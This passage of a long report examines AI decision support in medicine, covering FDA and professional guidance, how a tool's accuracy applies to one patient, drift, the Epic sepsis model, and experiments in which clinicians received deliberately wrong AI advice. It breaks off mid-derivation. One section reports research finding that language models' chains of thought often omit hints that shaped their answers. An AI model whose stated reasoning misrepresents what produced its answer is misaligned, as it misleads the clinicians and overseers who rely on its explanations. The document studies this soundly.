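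*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the FDA used to consider urgency under the third condition and now considers it under the fourth. The fourth makes more sense, because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but the doctor has less chance to examine it. National Law Review notes that at least one passage in the guidance still treats urgency as part of the third condition, perhaps by oversight.

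The FDA has also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single answer. Such software fails the third condition because, in the agency's view, it directs the clinician instead of advising her. But the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Making software invent alternatives when there are none seems pointless. But a doctor who sees only one drug may not think to ask whether there was a second, so it is especially important that she can see the basis for the recommendation.

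### Interpreting an output nobody can trace

FSMB does not want to ban algorithms that are too complex for humans to understand, and it concedes that a doctor may be unable to explain step by step how such a tool reached its recommendation. It still expects her to offer "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output", and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. She can give that explanation, but it is hard to see how she could honestly offer the interpretation if nobody knows how the tool reached its output.

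She could guess that the tool flagged the mole for its uneven border, but it may have responded to the lighting or a pen mark. If she tells the medical board that the border was the reason, she is claiming to know something she does not. Saying that it may have been the reason is honest but adds little, because an uneven border is a reason to worry about a mole whether or not the tool detected it.

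She could instead describe what the tool does in general. It compares a photograph with patterns it learned from moles examined by a laboratory, and it flags moles that score above a cut-off. This is accurate, and it shows the board that she knew what she was relying on. But the same description applies to any flagged mole, so at best it only partly explains how the tool arrived at "a particular output".

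The Medical Council of New Zealand has better wording, which requires a doctor to be able to "accurately interpret the AI's output for the individual patient". Doctors already do this with blood tests. The doctor has to know what the tool's flag means for the patient, including how often such flags are wrong, but does not have to reconstruct how the tool produced it.

FSMB's wording could also encourage dishonesty. A doctor whose licence is at stake has a strong motive to produce an interpretation, and she can easily get one from a chatbot. The board would struggle to tell a good guess from an invention, since nobody can check either against what the tool did. To address a similar problem with manufacturers, the AMA wants an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, to decide whether an algorithm is explainable, so that doctors do not have to rely on the developer's word.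 That would help with misleading explanations built into a product, but not with explanations that doctors make up themselves.

Boards could solve most of this by accepting "nobody knows what it picked up" as an answer to the first question, as long as the doctor has a good answer to the second. Having to admit this in every case would also give doctors a reason to prefer a readable tool when it is just as accurate.

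### Writing down disagreements

Several of these bodies expect more explanation from a doctor who disagrees with the AI than from one who follows it. FSMB says a doctor's notes should show how she used a tool's result, whether or not she followed it. She should be prepared to give a rationale for following a recommendation, and should document her rationale if she departs from it. In New Zealand, a doctor should note any use of AI that influences a clinical decision, but she needs to add her reasoning only if the use is outside usual practice or if rejecting a recommendation has significant implications for the patient. Jamieson reports that in Malaysia, a doctor who differs from the AI should tell the patient why.

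A doctor has good reasons to record a disagreement with the tool. The next doctor to open the file will see a flag and no surgery, and needs to know that this was deliberate. If the patient later becomes ill, the note also protects the first doctor from the suspicion that she ignored a warning. If she disagrees with the tool only occasionally, the notes take little of her time.

Requiring less explanation from a doctor when she agrees with a tool would be safe if her ordinary notes already gave her reasons for the decision. Notes often do this when two doctors agree, because each has examined the patient and can describe what she found. But a doctor who agrees with an opaque tool may have no reason except the tool's answer. The New Zealand rule then requires the least explanation when she is most likely not to have thought for herself.

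Suppose the tool clears a mole that the doctor finds suspicious. If she removes it anyway, she is rejecting the tool's advice and may have to write down why. If she accepts the tool's answer and sends the patient home, she only has to note that she used AI. Sending him home could kill him, and a reviewer would badly want to know what she had thought of the mole. But accepting the answer is less work, and a tired doctor could easily let that influence her. This is the automation bias that the FDA worries about.

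FSMB makes the imbalance worse by advising that a doctor's reason for disagreeing with the AI should generally be that following it would fall below the standard of care. This treats the AI's recommendation as the default. Often two treatments are both acceptable, and the patient prefers the one the AI ranked second. His preference is a good reason to choose it, even though following the AI would also have met the standard of care. The word "generally" allows for this, but the Malaysian guideline handles it better by telling the doctor to consider the patient's circumstances and wishes and to agree a way forward with him.

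The World Medical Association recommends that institutions track AI recommendations and compare them with doctors' final decisions, whether or not the two agree. A clinic that did this could notice that a doctor had never overruled the tool in 2,000 patients, and ask her about it. She might be relying on the tool blindly, or the tool might be very good. The association also says that nobody should use data about clinicians to punish them, so the clinic would have to treat her record as a reason for a conversation or further training.

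Before a surveying firm uses an AI system that will materially affect its service, it must assess in writing whether AI is the best tool for the task and what the alternatives are. But Pullinger and Rowlands let the firm do this in a standing policy that covers many jobs. Such a policy can explain why surveyors use AI to decide which parts of a building to inspect for faults, but not why one of them accepted the AI's advice to skip a particular roof.

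The skin clinic could fill this gap with little effort. The doctor would write one line about the mole before looking at the tool's answer, and another afterwards if she had changed her mind. She would do this whether or not she agreed with the tool, so agreeing would not save her time.

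## Applying average accuracy to one person

A patient whose mole the tool has flagged wants to know how likely he is to have cancer. The doctor in the skin clinic may have excellent evidence that the tool flags 90% of cancerous moles (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity), but the patient needs to know the share of people with flagged moles who have cancer (the positive predictive value). That share also depends on how common cancer is among the people the clinic tests.

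### What a flag means

Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients have cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have it, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who don't have it. Half of the 180 flags are right, so a patient with a flagged mole has a 50% chance of cancer.

In a clinic where only 2% of patients have cancer, the same tool flags 18 of the 20 people with cancer and 98 of the 980 without it. Only 18 of these 116 flags are right, or about 15.5%. If *p* is the share of tested patients who have the disease, the general formula is

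$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

and for the second clinic it gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.018}{0.116} \approx 0.155$$

The flag is still informative because it raises the patient's chance of cancer from 2% to 15.5%. If the tool had cleared his mole, the chance would have fallen to about 0.2%. Whether 15.5% justifies surgery depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the formula does not measure.

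Real tools can be much more lopsided than the invented one. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes PROVE-AI, a study in which an algorithm assessed 603 skin lesions, including 95 melanomas. The researchers had set it to miss very few cancers. It flagged 96.8% of the melanomas but cleared only 37.4% of the other lesions, so about 22% of its flags were right. At the same rates, in a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, only about 3% of its flags would be right, though fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the lesions it cleared would be melanomas. A doctor could use such a tool to reassure people, but she could conclude very little from a flag.

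She might also adjust the starting figure for the individual patient. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses such pre-test estimates, which would be high for heart disease in an obese patient over 60 with typical chest pain. If her patient's mole looks worrying, she might start from 20% instead of 2%, and the formula would give about 69%. But this assumes that the tool is as accurate for worrying moles as for others. If an uneven border raised both her estimate and the tool's result, she has counted the same evidence twice. Because the tool is opaque, she cannot tell whether this happened. A study could solve this by reporting the tool's accuracy separately for moles that doctors already found suspicious.

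### Which group the patient belongs to

The share of people with cancer varies from clinic to clinic, and in practice so do sensitivity and specificity. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives the example of the Wells score, which estimates whether a patient has a blood clot in a deep vein. Researchers developed it with hospital outpatients, and it does not rule out clots well enough in general practice. Similarly, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports that skin tools that match dermatologists on carefully selected images often do worse on smartphone photographs or in primary care.

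A tool can owe its accuracy to something other than the disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays. Given one random patient with a fracture and one without, it scored the patient with the fracture higher 78% of the time. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex and build, with similar pain and recent falls, the figure fell to 67%. When they also matched details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The model's accuracy had apparently come mostly from patterns in which patients get which X-rays, rather than from signs of fracture in the bone.

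The doctor therefore wants figures for people like her patient, but he resembles different people in different ways. Suppose he is 65 and has dark skin. In the clinic's records, 10% of patients over 60 had cancer, but only 2% of patients with dark skin did. Even if the tool is equally accurate in both groups, his chance of cancer after a flag is 50% if she goes by his age and 15.5% if she goes by his skin color. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 description of it.

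A narrower group, such as people over 60 with dark skin, resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer people, and the clinic may have seen only three. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports on 1,230 lesions that an AI system assessed for a British hospital trust. Only four came from patients recorded as African. Even if the system had been right about all four, a doctor could conclude almost nothing about its accuracy for such patients.

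Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid methods of predicting risk can give the same person very different results, because each person belongs to several groups with different levels of risk. Stern therefore criticises the common belief that everyone has one true risk. *Mass medicine vs. personalized medicine* likewise warns that if a treatment helped 70% of a group, the next patient who meets the same criteria does not necessarily have a 70% chance of benefiting. This is right, but 70% is still the doctor's best estimate if she knows nothing that sets the patient apart from the group. Her problem is harder when she knows something about the patient that may well matter but has no figures for it.

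The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed treating the probability as a degree of belief rather than a fact about the patient. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this does not help much, because the doctor still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape her belief.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that applying average accuracy to one person is a problem. A method is calibrated for a group if its probabilities match what happens there, so that about 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% chance of cancer do have cancer. On this view, one can choose a method that is calibrated for the groups one cares about. This is good advice for a hospital buying a tool, but somebody has to decide which groups to care about. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues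 that anyone with a general method for picking the right group for each person could look up the rate in that group and would not need the assurance of calibration. In practice, people know some of the groups that matter. Skin colour affects photographs and age affects the risk of cancer, so a hospital should check calibration by both, even if it cannot prove that nothing else matters.

Unlike a doctor with one patient, a hospital can also check what happened to a large group of people for whom two tools gave very different probabilities. The outcomes will show that at least one tool was wrong about the group. This improves the tools, but too late for a patient who has to decide this week.

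### When accuracy drifts

A tool's accuracy can also decline after researchers have tested it, a problem called drift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, a change in a tool's input data, from concept drift, a change in how that data relates to the outcome. A new laboratory instrument that gives slightly higher readings causes dataset drift. New treatment guidelines can cause concept drift, because patients who would once have died of a condition may now survive it.

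Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overstated that risk. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. It remained about as good at identifying which patients were at higher risk, so a surgeon could still have used it to decide whom to watch most closely. But if she had quoted its percentages to her patients at that point, she would have made surgery sound nearly three times as deadly as it was.

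If a tool warns that a patient is likely to die and the warning leads doctors to save him, the prediction can also look like a mistake. And the chance that a flagged patient has cancer can change even when the tool works as well as before. Suppose a flag means a 50% chance of cancer at a skin clinic where 10% of patients have it. If a public health campaign brings in many more worried people with harmless moles, and the share with cancer falls to 2%, a flag then means a 15.5% chance.

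Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that performance declined in 91% of them. The paper adds that this figure is not an estimate of how many medical tools will get worse.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

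*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

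Epic reported that its sepsis model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, but the Michigan researchers found 63%. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Epic had therefore trained the model largely to detect cases that doctors already knew about.

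The researchers found all this by comparing scores with outcomes, without needing to follow the model's reasoning. This favours the reliability view. But the model's inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who knew that might have suspected immediately that some alerts would add nothing to what she already knew. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. People can read such a model fairly easily if its owner lets them.

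*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with the third week after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

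In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital adjust it to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It outperformed the first version in all four. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

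| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | Specificity | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

With these cut-offs, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but nowhere else. Alerts were right more often at MetroHealth than in Michigan because the model had a higher specificity at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was less than half as common there, which should make alerts less trustworthy. The researchers think the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts outside hospital, and that very sick patients are harder to assess. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports a similar pattern for the first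 version, which did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients.

Even within one health system, a single figure can mislead. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Between 1.2% and 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. The model predicted sepsis better in the emergency department than in intensive care. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The researchers found no drift, but they looked for it over only about six months.

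According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. A doctor who had read only that "the Epic model" had improved could easily be relying on a study of a version their hospital doesn't use.

### What to ask about the tool and the patient

Before applying a tool's record to a patient, a professional should be able to answer these questions:

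- What exactly does a positive result mean, and over what period? HealthExec reports a warning by Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen that 95% of studies of AI for detecting acute kidney injury use only one of its two main diagnostic criteria. A doctor who gets an alert may not know which kind of injury it refers to.
- How common is the condition among the people she tests?
- At the cut-off she uses, how often does the tool miss the condition, and how often does it raise a false alarm?
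- Did the people in the study resemble this patient in the ways that are likely to matter, and how many of them did?
- Has anyone checked the tool locally since the software, the equipment or the mix of patients last changed?

The last question is hard for a small clinic to answer. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. If 2% of moles are cancerous, the skin clinic would have to examine about 5,000 moles to find 100 cancers, so it would probably have to pool its results with other clinics.

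The doctor doesn't need to know how the tool works to answer these questions. But the patient would not learn from her answers what in his photograph affected the result, or whether he is one of the 18 people with cancer or one of the 98 without. She also can't rule out an influence that nobody has thought to test for, such as a tattoo beside his mole, though she might be able to if she could read the model.

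## Checking the AI's answer in the individual case

Even a tool with an excellent local record is wrong about some patients, and professional bodies mostly expect doctors to catch those mistakes. FSMB tells doctors to apply their judgment to every output, and American law exempts some software from device regulation partly because a clinician can review the basis for its advice. These rules protect patients only if professionals tend to notice when an answer is wrong. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving them wrong answers.

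### Wrong answers about X-rays

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

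| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The experiment compared right suggestions only with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the same radiologists would have done without suggestions.

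In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme assess mammograms from 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers on their own, so they had the skill to find most of them, but they caught only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases when they had the tool, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

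False alarms did not have the same effect. In another 14 cases, the tool marked a harmless area as suspicious, and the readers correctly cleared more of these with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious unaided. With the tool, only two did, although it had put three marks on the images. Those marks had low scores, which may have reassured the readers. A wrong mark also gives readers a specific spot to check, which they don't have when the tool misses a cancer.

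The study was small, and its cases contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. But another study, in Milan, also found that radiologists follow bad advice. They followed deliberately incorrect AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

Regulators have suggested that explanations might help people spot such errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 American clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if they also saw explanations of its predictions. With a model the researchers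 had deliberately biased, their accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations only reduced the loss to 9.1 points.

The explanations may have helped a little, but the results are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of about 7 points. The explanations showed the biased model focusing on parts of the chest X-ray that had nothing to do with the illness. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model, but that "this was surprisingly not the case".

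### Wrong answers from chatbots

A chatbot gives its reasons in ordinary prose, which a doctor can read more easily than a coloured X-ray. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch a chatbot's mistakes. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

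Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The doctors could choose whether to use the chatbot, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did.

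The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026). They gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The result is encouraging, but the trial cannot show which kind of information helped, because these doctors saw both. Three other language models produced the traffic light, so it could easily be green for a wrong answer if all four models had learned the same mistake from similar text.

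Citations seem a better aid, because a doctor can read the cited source herself. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called CORA that looks up medical documents and cites them. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could change her own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

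Most of the harm came from citations that seemed to support a wrong answer. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, she kept her own answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign misleading citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. It was still reasonable for the doctors to give weight to a supporting source, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who checked saw one and 65.8% of the time when they did not.

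All of this evidence comes from tests, not from the care of real patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of chatbots have used fixed written cases. A doctor seeing a patient can ask another question or examine him again, which might expose a wrong answer. But she is also likely to be in more of a hurry, and if the tool is wrong only once in 50 cases, she would get little practice at catching its errors. Good advice usually helped the professionals in these experiments, so the results do not show that they are better off without AI. But the experiments do show that training, experience and a chance to look at the case are not enough to make professionals reliably catch wrong answers.

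### How a heat map is made

Heat maps and feature scores are the most common post-hoc explanations, and a doctor who uses one to check a tool should know what it measures. One way to make a heat map of a photograph is to calculate how much the tool's score *f* would change if pixel *i* became very slightly brighter:

$$\text{importance of pixel } i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

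The program does this for every pixel and paints the highest values red.

Feature scores do a similar job for tools that use a list of facts about the patient. A popular method called SHAP calculates them using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a tool puts the average patient's risk of a heart attack at 10% and this patient's at 24%, based on his age and blood pressure. It would put his risk at 16% from his age alone and 12% from his blood pressure alone. His age adds 6 percentage points if it is counted first and 12 if it is counted second, an average of 9. His blood pressure adds 2 or 8, an average of 5. These averages are the scores, and they add up to the 14-point difference between his risk and the average patient's.

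With 20 facts there are more than two billion billion possible orders, so programs often estimate the scores from a random sample. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that two runs can therefore name different facts as important for the same patient and the same tool. The paper also warns that an explanation can be false. For example, it could tell a loan applicant that her unstable employment counted against her when the model never used it.

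A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been above $3,000. Such an explanation is easier to trust because anyone with access to the model can change the income and run it again. But several counterfactual explanations may be true at once. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman about her income, her time in her job and the size of the loan, but not that the model would have approved her if she had been a man.

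### Whether it gives the tool's reasons

In 2021, Boris Babic and three co-authors argued in *Science* that post-hoc explanations in health care offer only the appearance of understanding. They mainly criticized fitting a simple, readable model to the outputs of an opaque one. The simple model only approximates the one that made the decision, and a different simple model might approximate it equally well but produce a different explanation.

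Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related objection the same year in *The Lancet Digital Health*. A heat map can show that a tool relied on one part of a chest X-ray, but not which feature of that part it used. The feature might have been a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart or a texture that no radiologist would notice. People tend to assume that the tool used the feature they would have looked for.

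These objections are convincing when someone uses a heat map to confirm a result, but heat maps are better at exposing a bad one. If the map highlights a pen mark beside a flagged mole, the doctor has a strong reason to distrust the flag, even if she cannot tell how the mark affected the result. She still has to notice the problem and act on it, and the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did not.

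The same method can be more useful to the people who build and test a tool. An engineer who compares heat maps for a thousand flagged moles will probably notice if many of them highlight pen marks, and can then test the tool on images with the marks removed. The results give the doctor better evidence about the tool before she uses it, which helps her more than a heat map she has to interpret during a ten-minute appointment.

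### Whether a chatbot's reasoning is its real reasoning

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Unlike a heat map, which is made after the result, these steps can influence the answer, because the model generates it from text that includes them. They may still not accurately describe what produced the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, add that users often see only a summary of the steps, which a smaller model may have written.

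Researchers can test whether a model's explanation matches its actual reasoning by slipping a hint into a question. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate explanation should mention it. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tried this with two models in 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But Lack and colleagues concluded in 2026 that nobody has conclusively shown any kind of post-hoc explanation to be a reliable guide to how a system reached an output, and they think chatbots have made this old problem worse.

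They would discourage people from asking models for reasons. This goes too far, because a reason can be useful even if it played no part in producing the answer. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a breathless patient has a blood clot in his lung, and cites his swollen calf and a recent long flight. The doctor can examine the calf and ask about the flight, and she already knows that both make a clot more likely. If she confirms both, she has her own good reason to order a scan, even if the chatbot was really responding to something else.

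A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Each reason may be true, but the text may leave out a symptom, such as a fever, that points to pneumonia. A doctor who checks only the facts the chatbot mentions will then confirm the mistake. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors to diagnose rare blood diseases, that biased suggestions greatly reduced this benefit, and that showing the doctors the chain of thought did not restore it. To use a chatbot's reasons safely, a doctor has to look for what they omit, which means examining the patient much as she would have without them.

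People may not check an AI's sources even when they are provided. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. The doctors who used CORA had to assess every citation, so they were probably more careful than a doctor would be at the end of a long shift.

### When the professional disagrees with the tool

Sometimes a doctor forms her own view and it differs from the tool's. She can then defer to the tool, overrule it or ask someone else.

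Many philosophers think you should become less confident when somebody just as capable and well informed disagrees with you, since they are as likely to be right as you are. In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered what happens when the other party is an opaque algorithm. Two doctors who disagree can compare their reasons, and often one realises she has missed something. A doctor can't do this with an opaque algorithm, so she doesn't know whether it has detected an early melanoma or reacted to a pen mark. Grote and Berens worried that doctors would then defer to the algorithm to protect themselves.

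Some philosophers would say that the doctor should defer to the tool anyway if it is better than she is. Lack and colleagues describe Linda Zagzebski's idea that the word of a real authority replaces your own weighing of the evidence rather than adding to it. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, rejects this picture for AI that assists clinicians. Hirmiz calls such a system an "epistemic nudge", neither the doctor's superior, nor her equal, nor her inferior. The term suggests a prompt to think again. That is a sensible way to treat a tool with an uncertain record, but it gives too little weight to a tool whose error rates are known and lower than the doctor's.

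Neither deferring nor overruling works as a general policy, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the skin clinic's tool correctly classifies 90% of both cancerous and harmless moles, the doctor on her own correctly classifies 80% of each, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 10,000 moles, 200 are cancerous. She and the tool will disagree on 2,600 moles, and the tool will be right on 1,800 of them, or 69%, which seems to favour deferring.

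But how often she is right depends on the kind of disagreement. The tool will flag 820 moles that she thinks are harmless, and only 36 of these (4.4%) will be cancerous, so when she doubts a flag, she is usually right. It will also clear 1,780 moles that she finds suspicious, of which 16 (0.9%) will be cancerous. She would be wrong to ignore the 36 cancers, but it would be harsh to operate on all 820 people to find them.

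Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a solution in 2022 that they called a rule of disagreement. The AI gives the second opinion. If it matches the doctor's, she can go ahead, and if it differs, she consults another human. Suppose an equally skilled colleague examines the 820 moles without knowing the doctor's or the AI's conclusions. The colleague will find about 186 suspicious, of which 29 (15.5%) will be cancerous, and will clear about 634, of which 7 (1.1%) will be cancerous. The doctor can now treat the two groups differently. The colleague can also give reasons, so the doctor can have the discussion that she could not have with the tool.

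The rule creates a lot of work for colleagues if a doctor and a tool disagree about a quarter of their patients, though a clinic could limit it to disagreements in which a colleague's view would change the treatment. More seriously, the rule does nothing when the doctor and the tool agree, even if both are wrong. They will both miss only 4 of the 200 cancers if she judges every mole for herself, but 20 if she looks at the tool's answer first and goes along with it, and the rule will not send those 20 patients to a colleague. This is a real risk, since the British mammogram readers found far fewer of the cancers the tool missed once they had seen its output.

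### What makes a check independent

A doctor's agreement with the tool is a further reason to believe its answer only if she could easily have disagreed. This is another reason for her to write a line about the mole before looking at the tool's answer. If she writes "symmetrical, one colour, unchanged for years" and the tool then clears the mole, the two judgments support each other. If she sees the tool's flag first and then finds a slightly uneven border, her observation adds little, because she was looking for something wrong and many harmless moles have uneven borders.

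It is less clear how much accuracy depends on whether the doctor or the AI judges first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors used AI for a first opinion and others for a second. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. A human check can therefore take time without improving accuracy. It may still matter to the patient, since a doctor who judged first can give him her own reasons.

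Clinicians can also influence a chatbot's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) ran 61 cases 20 times each through language models, on their own, after comments from an expert, and after misleading comments. The clinicians' input could push the models towards good recommendations or bad ones. A doctor who types "I think this is melanoma, do you agree?" should therefore take little reassurance from a yes. She would learn more by describing the mole without mentioning her suspicion.

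New evidence is better still. The doctor can feel the mole, ask whether it has changed, or send a sample to the laboratory. An official whose system reports that a claimant has hidden some income can ask for the claimant's payslips, which may show that the system counted one month's wages twice. She would learn little by rereading the file the system used or asking a colleague who sees the same warning. She can check the payslips without knowing how the system works, and they give her a reason for her decision that the claimant can examine and dispute.

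Sometimes a professional has nothing further to examine and no colleague who could do better than the tool. Its track record is then her only reason for following it, and saying that she has looked at the case and agrees adds no further reason.

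## Finding the value judgments in a recommendation

A doctor who has thoroughly checked a tool's answer still has to decide what to do about it. In the skin clinic where 2% of patients have cancer, a flagged mole has a 15.5% chance of being cancerous, given the tool's error rates. Suppose the clinic's software shows only the words "biopsy recommended" and not this figure. A biopsy here means cutting out the mole so that a laboratory can examine it. The recommendation combines an estimate of the patient's risk with a judgment that the risk is high enough to justify surgery. The clinic can test the estimate against laboratory results, but not the judgment, because whether 15.5% is high enough depends on how much it matters to catch a cancer early compared with avoiding an unneeded operation.

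### How much risk justifies a biopsy

Let *H* be the harm of an unneeded biopsy, including the scar and the risk of infection, and let *B* be the benefit of catching a cancer. If the patient's chance of cancer is *p*, a biopsy has a chance *p* of gaining *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of costing *H*. It is worth doing if

$$pB > (1 - p)H$$

Solving for *p* gives the decision threshold, the probability above which it makes sense to act:

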